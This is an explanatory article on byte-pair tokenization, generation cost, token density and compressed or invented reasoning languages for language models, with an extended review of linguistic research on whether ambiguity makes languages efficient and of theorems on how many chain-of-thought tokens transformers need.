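# Dense and compressed vocabularies for language models: what they save and what removing ambiguity costs

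## What tokens and vocabularies are, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding a piece. These pieces are called tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or generates in a single step. A model's vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can read and write. Because generating each token takes computation, researchers have proposed that models should work in something denser than ordinary English, such as larger tokens, clipped wording, formal notations or symbols of their own. An older view from linguistics and information theory holds that the looseness of ordinary language is useful, and that removing it makes a language worse in some other way.

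### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. If each character is a token, English needs fewer than a hundred distinct tokens, but the sequences become long. *Chapter 42*, an online textbook chapter on tokenizers, counts 97 character tokens in an 18-word passage of Shakespeare. Using whole words as tokens gives short sequences, but the vocabulary grows to hundreds of thousands of entries and still has no entry for a new name or a typing error.

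Most language models use a compromise, byte-pair encoding. Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress files, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts with single characters and a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer decides when to stop.

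The sample in *Chapter 42* has fifteen words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" five times and "widest" three times. It contains eleven different symbols, counting the end marker. The table shows the nine merges learned from that sample applied to a new phrase, "lowest newest". The underscore is the end marker, and spaces separate the tokens.

| Merge | Count in the sample | The phrase after the merge | Tokens |
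|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | l o w e s t _ n e w e s t _ | 14 |
| e + s | 8 | l o w es t _ n e w es t _ | 12 |
| es + t | 8 | l o w est _ n e w est _ | 10 |
| est + _ | 8 | l o w est_ n e w est_ | 8 |
| l + o | 7 | lo w est_ n e w est_ | 7 |
| lo + w | 7 | low est_ n e w est_ | 6 |
| low + _ | 5 | no change | 6 |
| n + e | 5 | low est_ ne w est_ | 5 |
| ne + w | 5 | low est_ new est_ | 4 |
| new + est_ | 5 | low est_ newest_ | 3 |

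The word "lowest" never occurs in the sample, but the tokenizer can represent it as "low" plus "est". "Newest" occurred often enough to get its own token. The tokenizer doesn't use meaning to choose tokens. They often look like sensible parts of words only because those parts recur.

Production tokenizers do the same at scale, usually starting from the 256 possible bytes so that they can encode any input. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. For efficiency, Sennrich and colleagues did not merge across word boundaries, and standard tokenizers kept that rule. A stock phrase such as "as a matter of fact" therefore takes at least five tokens, however often it occurs. A superword token breaks the rule by covering a phrase of several words.

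### Why output length drives delay and price

To generate a token, the model performs a forward pass: one run of the network, through all its layers, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, traces the cost to the way such a model breaks up the probability of a text:

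P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so the pass for the tenth token cannot begin until the ninth token exists. Generating a text of *n* tokens therefore takes *n* passes in sequence, and extra hardware does not reduce that number. The model also keeps intermediate results for each token in memory for later passes to reuse, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

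This does not apply to the prompt, the text that the user supplies, because all its tokens exist from the start and the network can process them in parallel. *ForgeMegakernel*, a 2026 paper on faster generation, describes the prompt stage as limited by how fast the chip can calculate, and generation as limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

Microsoft's formula for the resulting delay on its Azure service multiplies the number of tokens generated by the average time between tokens, then adds the time to the first token. If the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds (invented but plausible figures), an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 20.5 seconds and one of 500 tokens about 10.5. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide offers the rule of thumb that halving the output may roughly halve the delay, while halving the prompt may save only 1 to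 5%.

Prices follow the same pattern. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gave $8 and $40 for that model, the company's most capable on general sale. Both companies charged five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads.

The rule of one pass per token has exceptions. In speculative decoding, as Jin describes it, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that fit its own probabilities. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several at once. Speculative decoding may already remove some of the delay that a denser vocabulary would remove, since the stretches of text that are easiest to merge into one token are probably also the ones that a draft model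 predicts correctly. The compute and price per token can also change. A larger vocabulary makes each pass take somewhat more compute, and a company whose tokens came to carry more text could charge more for each.

### Reasoning and answer are two texts

Much of what a current model generates is intermediate reasoning that it writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this reasoning chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They obtained it by showing the model a few worked solutions to imitate. Companies have since trained models to reason this way without being shown examples. The recorded chain of thought for one problem is called a reasoning trace.

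OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide gives an example of a request that used 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. At the GPT-6 Astra prices above, that request costs about six cents, including a little over five cents for reasoning. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but shows the customer at most a summary of them.

A model could in principle reason in a compressed code and then answer in plain English. Objections that such a code would be unpleasant to read, or too blunt for polite conversation, apply to its use in answers, but hardly at all to its use in reasoning. However, developers read reasoning traces to find out where a solution went wrong, and a trace in a private code is of little use to them. Whatever language the model reasons in, the user's question still arrives in ordinary language, with any ambiguity it contains.

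### Bits and conditional entropy

To compare how much different tokens carry, one needs a unit. Information theory uses the bit: the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. For any set of outcomes with probabilities *p*, the average uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A flip of a fair coin gives exactly 1 bit of information. A flip of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits on average, because its outcome is easier to predict.

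Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and writes the result on a card, and half of such cards get smudged and become unreadable. A clean card leaves no uncertainty about the coin and a smudged one leaves 1 bit, so the conditional entropy of the coin given the card is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

The information a token carries depends on how predictable it is from the text before it. After "once upon a", the word "time" is close to certain and carries almost no bits, yet generating it takes a full forward pass, the same as generating the number that solves a maths problem. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, base their case for superword tokens on this mismatch. Set phrases such as "let me reconsider" take several passes to generate but add nothing new after the first word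 or so.

A token drawn from a vocabulary of size V can carry at most log₂ V bits. That limit is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 17.2 bits for the 151,669 tokens of the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues used. Ordinary text stays far below both limits, so improvement has to come from making tokens less predictable rather than from raising the limit.

### Three ways of raising token density

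Token density is how much content one token carries on average. Zhao and colleagues separate compression of the vocabulary, of the content and of the medium itself. The three behave differently, and a slightly reworded problem from Wei and colleagues illustrates how. A server room holds 9 computers, and workers add 5 a day for 4 days. How many are there now? The counts below treat every word, number and sign as one token; a real tokenizer's counts would differ by a few.

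| Method | The reasoning | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | The room starts with 9 computers. Workers add 5 computers each day for 4 days. So they add 5 × 4 = 20 computers. In total there are 9 + 20 = 29 computers. | 38 |
| Merged strings | The same text, with "each day for", "So they add" and "In total there are" as one token each | 31 |
| Terser wording | 5 × 4 = 20. 9 + 20 = 29. | 12 |
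| New symbols | ◆ 20 ▲ 29 | 4 |
| Vectors | No text | Perhaps 2 forward passes |

Merging frequent strings into single tokens changes only the number of passes, so a reader still sees the same four sentences. Terser wording changes the text by leaving out what the 20 refers to, which a reader must then recover from the question.

New symbols and vectors go further, because they replace the words. An abstract token is a new symbol with no meaning in human language, which a model learns to use in reasoning. In this example, the model has learned to write ◆ where it would otherwise have spelled out the multiplication. A continuous thought is a vector, a long list of numbers that the network holds after each pass and would normally use to choose a token. The software instead feeds the vector back in as the next input, and nobody can read it as text.

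"Content" needs to be defined each time, because different measures of it can disagree. The ordinary wording has 154 characters in 38 tokens, about four per token, while the terse version has 24 characters in 12 tokens, or two per token. The terse version is therefore about half as dense in characters, but about three times as dense in reasoning steps, since both versions contain two calculations and the terse one uses 6 tokens for each instead of 19.

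### Density, ambiguity and checkability

A notation can be compact, exact or verifiable without being the other two. Proposals for a better machine language often promise all three, as if they came together.

An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings and context decides between them. For example, "They add 5 computers to 4 rooms" can mean five computers in all or five in each room. Underspecification is milder. The word "computer" has one meaning here but leaves open whether the machine is a laptop. A language can remove ambiguity without removing underspecification, and presumably must leave some underspecification, since no sentence states every detail.

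A checkable notation has steps that a program can parse, execute or prove. The expression 9 + 5 * 4 is dense and checkable, since any computer can evaluate it to 29. Writing it with variables named "computers_in_room_at_start" and "computers_added_per_day" makes it several times longer but no less exact or checkable. The note "+5, 4 rooms" is short but ambiguous. A private code in which ◆ stands for exactly one operation is unambiguous, but it is not checkable if no program implements it. Superword tokens increase density without affecting ambiguity or checkability, because the words stay the same.

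The computer checks that 9 + 5 * 4 makes 29, but not that this was the right sum for the question. If the workers took the fourth day off, the calculation passes the check and the answer is still wrong.

### The three disputed claims

**Whether denser languages save tokens without losing accuracy is in dispute.** They save tokens almost by definition, but they may lose accuracy because each token is also a chance for the network to compute. Removing a predictable word loses nothing for the reader, but it also removes a forward pass that may have computed something useful for a later step. Accuracy may also suffer because models learn from human writing, and little or none of it uses a new token or notation.

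**Removing ambiguity narrows what a language can express.** In the strong version of this claim, some things become impossible to say. In the weak version, everything can still be said, but some things take longer because a short expression can no longer have several meanings that readers tell apart from context. For example, "They add 5 computers to each of 4 rooms" needs the two words "each of" to make clear that every room gets 5. If the weak version is true, there is a tradeoff between exactness and density, which is a problem for anyone who promises both.

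**Verbose reasoning improves answers.** One reason to expect this, given by Wei and colleagues, is that splitting a problem into steps lets a model spend more computation on problems that need more steps. But "verbose" can mean more steps or more words per step, and this argument supports only more steps. Whether using fewer words would hurt depends on why written reasoning would help. It might help because the text stores intermediate results, such as the 20 above, in which case twelve tokens should work as well as thirty-eight. It might help because each token gives the model another pass, whatever the word, in which case cutting words cuts reasoning. Or full sentences may help because they resemble the text the model learned from, in which case a terse or invented language would do worse until the model had been trained in it at length.

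## The information-theoretic case for ambiguity

The best-known argument that exactness makes messages longer comes from Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2012). In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, they argue that any efficient means of communication will look ambiguous to someone who sees its messages without their context, and that ambiguity lets a language reuse its easiest words. They were replying to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 2002 cited ambiguity as a sign that language is badly designed for communication. The argument about context is mathematical, but the one about easy words is partly a claim about how human vocabularies developed, and critics have concentrated on it.

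### Why an efficient message looks ambiguous

Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, and let C be everything the listener already has to go on: earlier sentences, the setting, general knowledge. A listener who ignores the context starts with an uncertainty of H(M), the entropy of the meanings. A listener who uses the context starts with the conditional entropy

H(M | C) = Σ P(c) × [−Σ P(m | c) log₂ P(m | c)]

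The part in square brackets is the uncertainty in one context, and the outer sum averages it over all contexts. If context gives any information about meaning, H(M | C) is smaller than H(M). This theorem holds for any meanings and contexts.

An efficient message supplies only the H(M | C) bits the listener lacks. But Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that resolving H(M) bits of uncertainty without errors takes at least H(M) bits. So a person who receives the efficient message without its context can't always tell what it means. The shortfall, H(M) − H(M | C), is the information the context would have supplied.

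Suppose a small language has to express eight equally likely meanings, four that come up only at baseball games and four that come up only in kitchens.

| Word | At a baseball game | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | the player who throws | a jug |
| batter | the player who hits | cake mixture |
| plate | home base | a dish |
| fly | a ball hit high | an insect |

Picking one meaning out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four of the meanings belong to the kitchen and four to another place, a listener who knows the place needs only 2 bits, and the same four words can serve both places. With eight separate words, the third bit would only identify the place, which the listener already knows. A hundred remarks would take 300 binary digits in the unambiguous code and 200 in the ambiguous one, with no misunderstanding as long as the listener knows the place.

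The saving shrinks when context is less reliable. If one in ten remarks in the kitchen were about baseball, and one in ten at the game were about cooking, a listener who guessed the topic from the location would misunderstand one remark in ten. Avoiding every mistake would then take at least 2.47 bits per remark, with 2 to pick the word and 0.47 to identify the topic. The ambiguous code would save about half a bit instead of a full bit.

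The theorem also doesn't imply that every ambiguous language is efficient. As Piantadosi and colleagues point out, a language could leave out information that the context does not supply, and then its users would misunderstand each other. The note "+5, 4 rooms" has this flaw if nothing else in the problem settles whether each room gets five computers.

The argument assumes that speaker and listener use nearly the same code and are equally able to use the context, which is often untrue of strangers. A model reading its own reasoning trace fits this assumption about as closely as possible, because the same network writes and reads the trace with the same text available. So if ambiguous shorthand works well anywhere, it should work in private reasoning. A developer who reads the trace afterwards, or a program that checks it, has less context and may need the information the shorthand omits.

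The theorem is also about bits, and removing ambiguity can take more bits without taking more tokens. A model needs one forward pass to write "pitcher", and it would also need only one to write a single token that means only the jug. A designer can remove ambiguity by adding existing words, as in "baseball bat", which takes more tokens, or by creating new words, which makes the vocabulary larger.

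### Does context really do the work?

Piantadosi and colleagues concede that the context argument makes few testable predictions beyond the existence of ambiguity. A related idea is easier to test, namely that if ambiguous words rely on context, they should appear in more informative contexts. Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020) tested this on Wikipedia text in *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*. They estimated a word's ambiguity from how much a language model's internal vectors for it vary between sentences, and measured how hard the word is to predict from the words around it. In all 18 languages, the more ambiguous words were easier to predict.

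That fits the theory, though the measure of ambiguity is rough. In English, its correlation with the number of senses a dictionary lists was only 0.40. The result also suggests a drawback of ambiguity that the kitchen example hides. In that example the context was already there, but in text it is largely other words, which someone also has to write.

People also use ambiguous words when context doesn't help. The linguist Thomas Wasow reviews the evidence in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*. In an experiment by Victor Ferreira and colleagues, participants described a picture to a partner who could see both a baseball bat and a flying bat. About 40% of the time, they just said "bat". When the partner could see two flying bats of different sizes, they added "big" or "small" 99% of the time. Speakers evidently notice more readily that two objects look alike than that they share a name. Some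 real ambiguity is therefore an oversight, and a designed language could drop it without losing any efficiency.

### Reusing the easiest words

The second argument of Piantadosi and colleagues is based on differences in how much effort words take. Short, common words made of familiar sound sequences are easier to say and recognise. Suppose one meaning has a one-syllable word and another has a three-syllable word, and the two meanings never come up in the same context. If people express each meaning 100 times, they say 400 syllables. If both meanings share the short word, they say 200, and nobody gets confused.

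Pilots using the NATO alphabet say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B", which takes longer but is easier to understand over a noisy radio. Pronouns, by contrast, are short but ambiguous, since "she" could refer to a great many people.

This argument assumes that listeners can work out the intended meaning with little effort. Piantadosi and colleagues take that premise from the linguist Stephen Levinson, who wrote that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". Similarly, reading is much cheaper than writing for language models. Some researchers go further and call natural language itself a bottleneck for models.

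The argument also depends on easy words being scarce, but Wasow points out that English leaves many pronounceable words unused, such as "gub", "rit", "mim", "leck" and "plig". Easy words are even less scarce for a model, since a token takes one pass however many letters it has. A token is probably easy for a model if it appeared often in training, and by that standard every newly invented token starts out hard.

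### The tests in English, German and Dutch

If languages reuse easy words, easy words should have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this with CELEX, a database of dictionary words and their pronunciations. They counted how many dictionary words share each pronunciation, treating the noun and the verb "experiment" as two words.

| Language | Pronunciations | Dictionary words | Words per pronunciation |
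|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65,417 | 77,243 | 1.18 |
| German | 310,668 | 319,579 | 1.03 |
| Dutch | 277,522 | 292,563 | 1.05 |

They then tested whether short, frequent and typical-sounding pronunciations were shared by more words, using a regression that separates the three effects. Shorter and more frequent pronunciations were shared by more words in English, German and Dutch. Typical-sounding ones were also shared by more words in German and Dutch, but in English that effect was negligible and slightly in the opposite direction.

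A second test covered related senses of one word, such as running to a shop and running one's fingers through one's hair. It included 20,582 English nouns with 41,206 senses, 3,175 verbs with 10,358 and 1,536 adjectives with 3,770. Again, the easier words had more senses. With the other measures held constant, a word one standard deviation rarer than average had at least 37% fewer extra senses, and a word one standard deviation longer had at least 14% fewer. A third test, on syllables, gave mostly the same pattern, but in German longer syllables appeared in more words, contrary to the prediction.

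Piantadosi and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to explain such results without a pressure for efficiency. Others soon managed it.

### Vocabularies made at random

In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller imagined a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar. Its short "words" would recur more often than its long ones, as in real languages, even though the monkey isn't trying to save effort. In *Miller's monkey updated* (2020), Caplan, Kodner and Yang replaced the monkey with a program that strings sounds together with the probabilities found in real English, German or Dutch, until it has as many different words as the real language. The number of times a word comes up serves as its frequency. The program then assigns the remaining meanings at random, with each word's chance of getting one proportional to its frequency.

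This process has no speaker, listener or context, yet in all ten runs its vocabularies reproduced every significant correlation that Piantadosi and colleagues had found. One of those correlations is almost assumed, though, since frequent words will end up with more meanings if they have a better chance of gaining them. A defender of the efficiency view could say that this amounts to reusing easy words. But the pattern appears even when it benefits nobody, so it can't by itself be evidence of a benefit.

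Caplan and colleagues also took 29,060 English word forms that existed in 1900, had a version of the program add new words and meanings, and compared the result with the changes English speakers had made by 2000. New English words averaged 7.23 sounds and the program's averaged 5.86, so on this measure English was less efficient than a random process. Part of the gap probably arises because people build words like "riboflavin" from existing parts, which the program can't do.

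The comparison is also less one-sided for old words that gained new meanings, which is where ambiguity arises. These words were shorter than those that gained no meanings in both real English and the program's version, but the t statistic for the difference was larger in real English (56, against 30 for the program).

### Homophones compared with chance

Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen tested whether real languages have more homophones than chance would produce. For each of five languages, they generated ten artificial vocabularies with the same sound patterns and word lengths as the real one (Trott 2020, *Why do human languages have homophones?*). The artificial vocabularies had more homophones than the real ones, which suggests that languages, if anything, avoid homophones. Some artificial Dutch words had over a hundred meanings, while no word in real Dutch had more than three or four homophones.

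That result depends on how well the program has learned the sound patterns. *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that Trott and Bergen's program had largely memorised its training words. It needed 13.6 bits to encode an English word it had been trained on and 28.1 bits for a new one. A program that has memorised words keeps reproducing them, which inflates the number of homophones. A small neural network generalised far better, needing 18.8 bits for trained words and 19.9 for new ones.

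Pimentel and colleagues then measured how likely two randomly drawn dictionary entries are to sound the same. They expressed this probability in bits, which convert into odds as follows.

| Language | Real vocabulary | Trott and Bergen's program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| German | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Dutch | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 37,000 |

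English has somewhat fewer homophones than the better chance baseline predicts, and Dutch has more. The difference for German is not significant. Pimentel and colleagues found no consistent pressure for or against homophones.

Trott and Bergen (2022) returned to the subject in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?* to ask which words have the homophones. They used each real word's length and sound pattern to predict how many homophones it should have. For the sound shared by "steak" and "stake", they predicted about 5.9 homophones, but it has 2. Across English, Dutch, German, French, Japanese and Mandarin, the shortfall was larger for more frequent words. With each tenfold increase in frequency, the shortfall grew by about half a homophone in English and almost two in Dutch. This time they also repeated the analysis with a neural network and got the same result.

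Frequent words still have more homophones than rare ones, as Piantadosi and colleagues found, but fewer than one would expect from their sounds. Trott and Bergen interpret this as a sign that vocabularies save listeners more effort than they save speakers. They studied only homophones, and they acknowledge that languages may favour words with several related senses, which people find easier to learn.

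None of these studies affects the theorem about context, which would hold even if every human vocabulary had arisen by accident. Caplan and colleagues weaken the evidence for the argument about easy words. Trott and Bergen do too, and they also question the premise, shared by both arguments, that working out the intended meaning takes little effort. If it took no effort, there would be no reason for the most heavily used words to have fewer homophones than expected.

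For someone designing a language for machines, the effects of ambiguity matter more than its origin. Even if English became ambiguous by accident, the ambiguity may still make it shorter.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The stronger objection to an unambiguous language is that it could express less. Whether it does depends on what the designer removes. Wasow distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness, in which an expression has one meaning with imprecise boundaries. "Trillion" is ambiguous because it can mean 10¹² or 10¹⁸, but it is vague when someone says they have a trillion things to do. Underspecification differs from both because it only leaves out a detail.

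| | Example | What is unclear | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "They keep bats." | Which of two meanings applies | Add a word, or use a different one |
| Vagueness | "It is a tall building." | Where tall begins | State a height |
| Underspecification | "Someone took the file." | Who, when and why | Add the details, if the speaker knows them |

Languages differ in which details they let a speaker leave out. Wasow quotes an example from the linguist Charles Fries, who was drawing on Edward Sapir. A sentence about a man, a bear and a killing has to make clear which of them died, but it need not include when it happened, how long it took or how the speaker knows. In practice English does require the time, since "killed" and "will kill" are different forms, but Mandarin does not.

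A language can remove ambiguity without losing any of these meanings. It can give each meaning its own expression, and it never runs out of expressions because it can always make longer ones. A language with only four words has four one-word messages but sixteen two-word messages, more than enough for the eight meanings of baseball and cookery. It could also add four words, so that each meaning has its own word.

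The exception is deliberate double meaning. Wasow mentions the diplomatic reply "Nothing would please me more" and the "lifetime guarantee" that covers the lifetime of the product. A pun depends on both readings at once, so an unambiguous language could only describe it. Losing double meanings would hurt comedy and perhaps diplomacy, but it probably wouldn't hurt a model solving an equation.

Banning underspecification is much more serious. Suppose a grammar required every report of a theft to state whether there was one thief or several, whether it happened before or after noon, and whether the speaker saw it. A speaker who knew none of this would have to guess or list all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, joined by "or". With ten such details, the list would have 1,024 entries. If the grammar had a marker for "not stated", the speaker would need only ten markers, or none if leaving a detail out already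 meant "not stated".

So exactness narrows what a language can express when the language forces its users to fill in details, but not in general. "Let x be a whole number" is about as exact as a sentence can be, and it leaves open which number x is. Much of mathematics depends on leaving things open in this way, and a reasoning model needs to do the same whenever it has not yet worked something out.

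The blog post *Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages* defends the stronger claim that a language must be ambiguous to be expressive at all. It defines a language as ε-ambiguous if each message has one dominant meaning, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and all other meanings share the rest. This seems a reasonable description of English. It also offers a simple explanation of why context helps. If two independent clues each leave a 10% chance of error, together they leave roughly 1%.

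But the post then says that ε must be above zero, because otherwise every sentence would have to specify the speaker's intention in full. That confuses ambiguity with underspecification. Programming languages are a counterexample, since a programmer can combine their expressions without limit and each program still has a single parse. Shannon's work doesn't support the claim either. It shows that a sender can make errors as rare as desired, even over a noisy channel, provided the sender doesn't exceed the channel's capacity.

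### Lojban and Ithkuil

People have designed languages to be exact. Lojban, which the Logical Language Group has developed since 1987, bases its grammar on formal logic, and a computer can parse each sentence in only one way. A Lojban sentence therefore can't have two structures, as "I saw the man with the telescope" does in English.

Lojban's grammar does not fully determine what a compound means. *Gerku* means dog and *zdani* means house or nest, but in *gerku zdani* the grammar determines only that *gerku* modifies *zdani*. The phrase could refer to a kennel, a house shaped like a dog or a house full of pictures of dogs. One could call this ambiguity, or say that the phrase has one very broad meaning, "a house that has something to do with dogs". Either way, the listener needs context to tell which kind of house the speaker has in mind.

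Lojban speakers can be exact by using either a longer phrase or a larger vocabulary. The phrase *zdani be lo gerku*, "a house for a dog", spells out the relation but takes four words instead of two. Speakers can instead use the single word *gerzda*, which has a fixed definition that everyone has to learn. Those who want to avoid both the longer phrase and the extra word can use the loose compound.

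Lojban also lets speakers leave details unspecified. Tense and number are optional, and the word *zo'e* fills a place in the sentence that the speaker prefers not to specify. The designers removed ambiguity from the grammar but kept underspecification, so Lojban's exactness does little to limit what its speakers can express.

Ithkuil, which John Quijada first published in 2004, aims to be both explicit and concise. In a well-known example, two Ithkuil words translate a nineteen-word English sentence about a rugged mountain range. This is possible because each word carries many grammatical markings. A speaker who mentions a group of trees has to mark how the trees are arranged and whether they serve a common purpose. Some of these categories have neutral values, but the speaker must still choose a value each time.

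Ithkuil shows that an explicit language can be short in words and syllables. Its brevity requires a large inventory of sounds, a very complicated grammar and a great deal of thought per sentence, and nobody is known to speak it fluently. The brevity might not help a language model either, because existing tokenizers were trained on almost no Ithkuil and would probably split each of those two long words into many tokens.

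### Can a language for AI be both concise and unambiguous?

Wang and Wen (2025), in *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System*, propose a language that would be unambiguous and use fewer tokens than English. Each sentence would have one parse and each symbol one meaning, with as little reliance on context as possible. Developers would translate a model's training text into this language and train the model only on the translation. The system would then translate users' questions into the language and translate the answers back. Wang and Wen report no results, but they suggest comparing two models of the same size, one trained on a toy version of the language and one on English.

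By the theorem about context, no language can be as short as possible and also make sense without context, but this doesn't rule out a new language that is both shorter and less ambiguous than English. In the baseball and kitchen example, the shortest code that uses context needs 2 bits and the shortest that ignores it needs 3. If English used 5, because of irregular forms and words that the reader could have guessed, a well-designed unambiguous language would save 2 bits, though it would be 1 bit longer than the shortest code that uses context.

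The drawbacks of removing ambiguity depend on the kind of ambiguity. They are fairly small for words with several senses. The English nouns that Piantadosi and colleagues tested had two senses each on average, so giving every sense its own token would roughly double the vocabulary. That would add only one bit per token, and no text would use more tokens. But the model would see each token about half as often in training, and Wang and Wen acknowledge that models may learn rare tokens less well.

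Removing ambiguity from sentence structure may also take little extra text, at least in principle. Wasow cites an early parsing program that found 455 structures for one ordinary request for sales figures. Picking one of the 455 takes at most 8.8 bits, which is less than a single token can carry. Brackets, the usual method, would take several tokens, most of them wasted because a reader who knows what sales figures are can already rule out nearly all of the structures.

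Reliance on context is hard to remove because a word like "it" can refer to anything in the text so far, and no vocabulary can hold a separate token for every possible referent. Programmers and mathematicians deal with this by defining a short name and then using it. But x can mean different things in different proofs, so a reader needs the line that defines it. These notations are short and unambiguous because they rely on context that the writer has stated explicitly. Wang and Wen could have much of what they want if they no longer wanted each sentence to stand alone.

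Translating a problem into a strictly unambiguous language can also introduce errors. For example, "They add 5 computers to 4 rooms" can mean 5 computers or 20. The translator has to choose one meaning before the reasoning starts, when the system has the least information about the problem. If that choice is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is correct. To avoid this, the language needs a way to write "5 or 20, not yet settled", and the translator has to notice the ambiguity.

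## Theory of how much reasoning text a model needs

A model reads every token it has written when it computes the next one, so its reasoning trace is part of a calculation as well as a message. Information theory treats a word that the reader could have guessed as wasted, which is fair for a message, but such a word may still help the model calculate. Computer scientists have proved theorems, most of them since 2023, about how many tokens of reasoning different problems need. Some of these theorems limit how far a model's reasoning can be shortened, but they leave plenty of room for a denser vocabulary.

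### Why tokens are part of the calculation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token in the text, using attention to select and combine the vectors that the layer below computed for that token and earlier tokens. A result can therefore move up only one layer at a time, so a model with 30 layers can perform only about 30 steps that each depend on the previous one.

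Later passes reuse the vectors of earlier tokens, but this reuse alone does not make the calculation deeper, because a vector from layer 5 feeds only into layer 6 and above. A result can get from the top layer back to the bottom only as a token. A 30-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore perform up to 3,000 steps in a row, but only if the tokens record what the later steps need.

A token that was certain in advance, such as the "time" in "once upon a time", adds no information to the earlier words. Merging such a phrase into one token should therefore reduce the number of forward passes without removing any of the steps that depend on each other. Removing the 20 from "5 × 4 = 20" is riskier because the next calculation uses it.

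### Tracking shuffles of five objects

Work is serial if each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel if the steps can happen at the same time. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a model has to work out their final order from a long list of shuffles.

| Shuffle | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
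| Reverse the first three | A B E C D |

The model can't just count how often each shuffle occurs, because the order matters. Applying the second shuffle before the first would give A E B C D instead of E B A C D. If each instruction instead turned a dial by some number of notches, the final position would depend only on the total, and a network could add up the whole list at once.

Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and picking one of 120 takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. In English, a model might write "After the second shuffle, the order is E, B, A, C, D." That is 18 tokens if every word, letter and punctuation mark counts as one. A vocabulary with a token for each order needs only one, and the 120 new tokens barely enlarge a vocabulary of 150,000. For 1,000 shuffles, the model would write 1,000 tokens instead of 18,000. The shorter text still records everything the model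 needs to continue, because the next order depends only on the current order and the next shuffle.

Dense tokens remove the English phrase, but the 1,000 steps remain. To write fewer steps, the model would have to combine several shuffles in one pass and write down, for example, only every tenth order. Two shuffles in a row always amount to a single shuffle, so a network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. The number of layers limits how many shuffles fit in one pass. If each round takes one layer, 2 layers could handle 4 shuffles, 4 layers could handle 16, and 8 layers could handle 256.

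He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many shuffles small transformers can track. The test used only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce, because with all 120 a model could rule out half the answers by counting the odd shuffles. Each shuffle was one token. Without writing anything, models with 2 layers tracked about 8 shuffles, those with 4 layers about 30 and those with 8 layers about 110, even on longer lists.

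Models that wrote down the order after every shuffle answered correctly at every list length, up to the maximum of 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the written orders with random or meaningless tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 orders.

### What different numbers of steps can achieve

The theorems describe how the number of reasoning tokens has to grow with n, the length of the input. They compare transformers with older models of computation, especially circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. Gates in these circuits can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. TC⁰ includes counting,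 sorting, multiplication and division.

| Reasoning tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as the 120 orders of the cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

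Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results for linear and polynomial numbers of tokens. Shortly before, Feng and colleagues had shown that written steps let a transformer solve a particular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve without them. Merrill and Sabharwal showed more generally that a transformer can use t reasoning tokens to solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in t steps. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, one step at a time.

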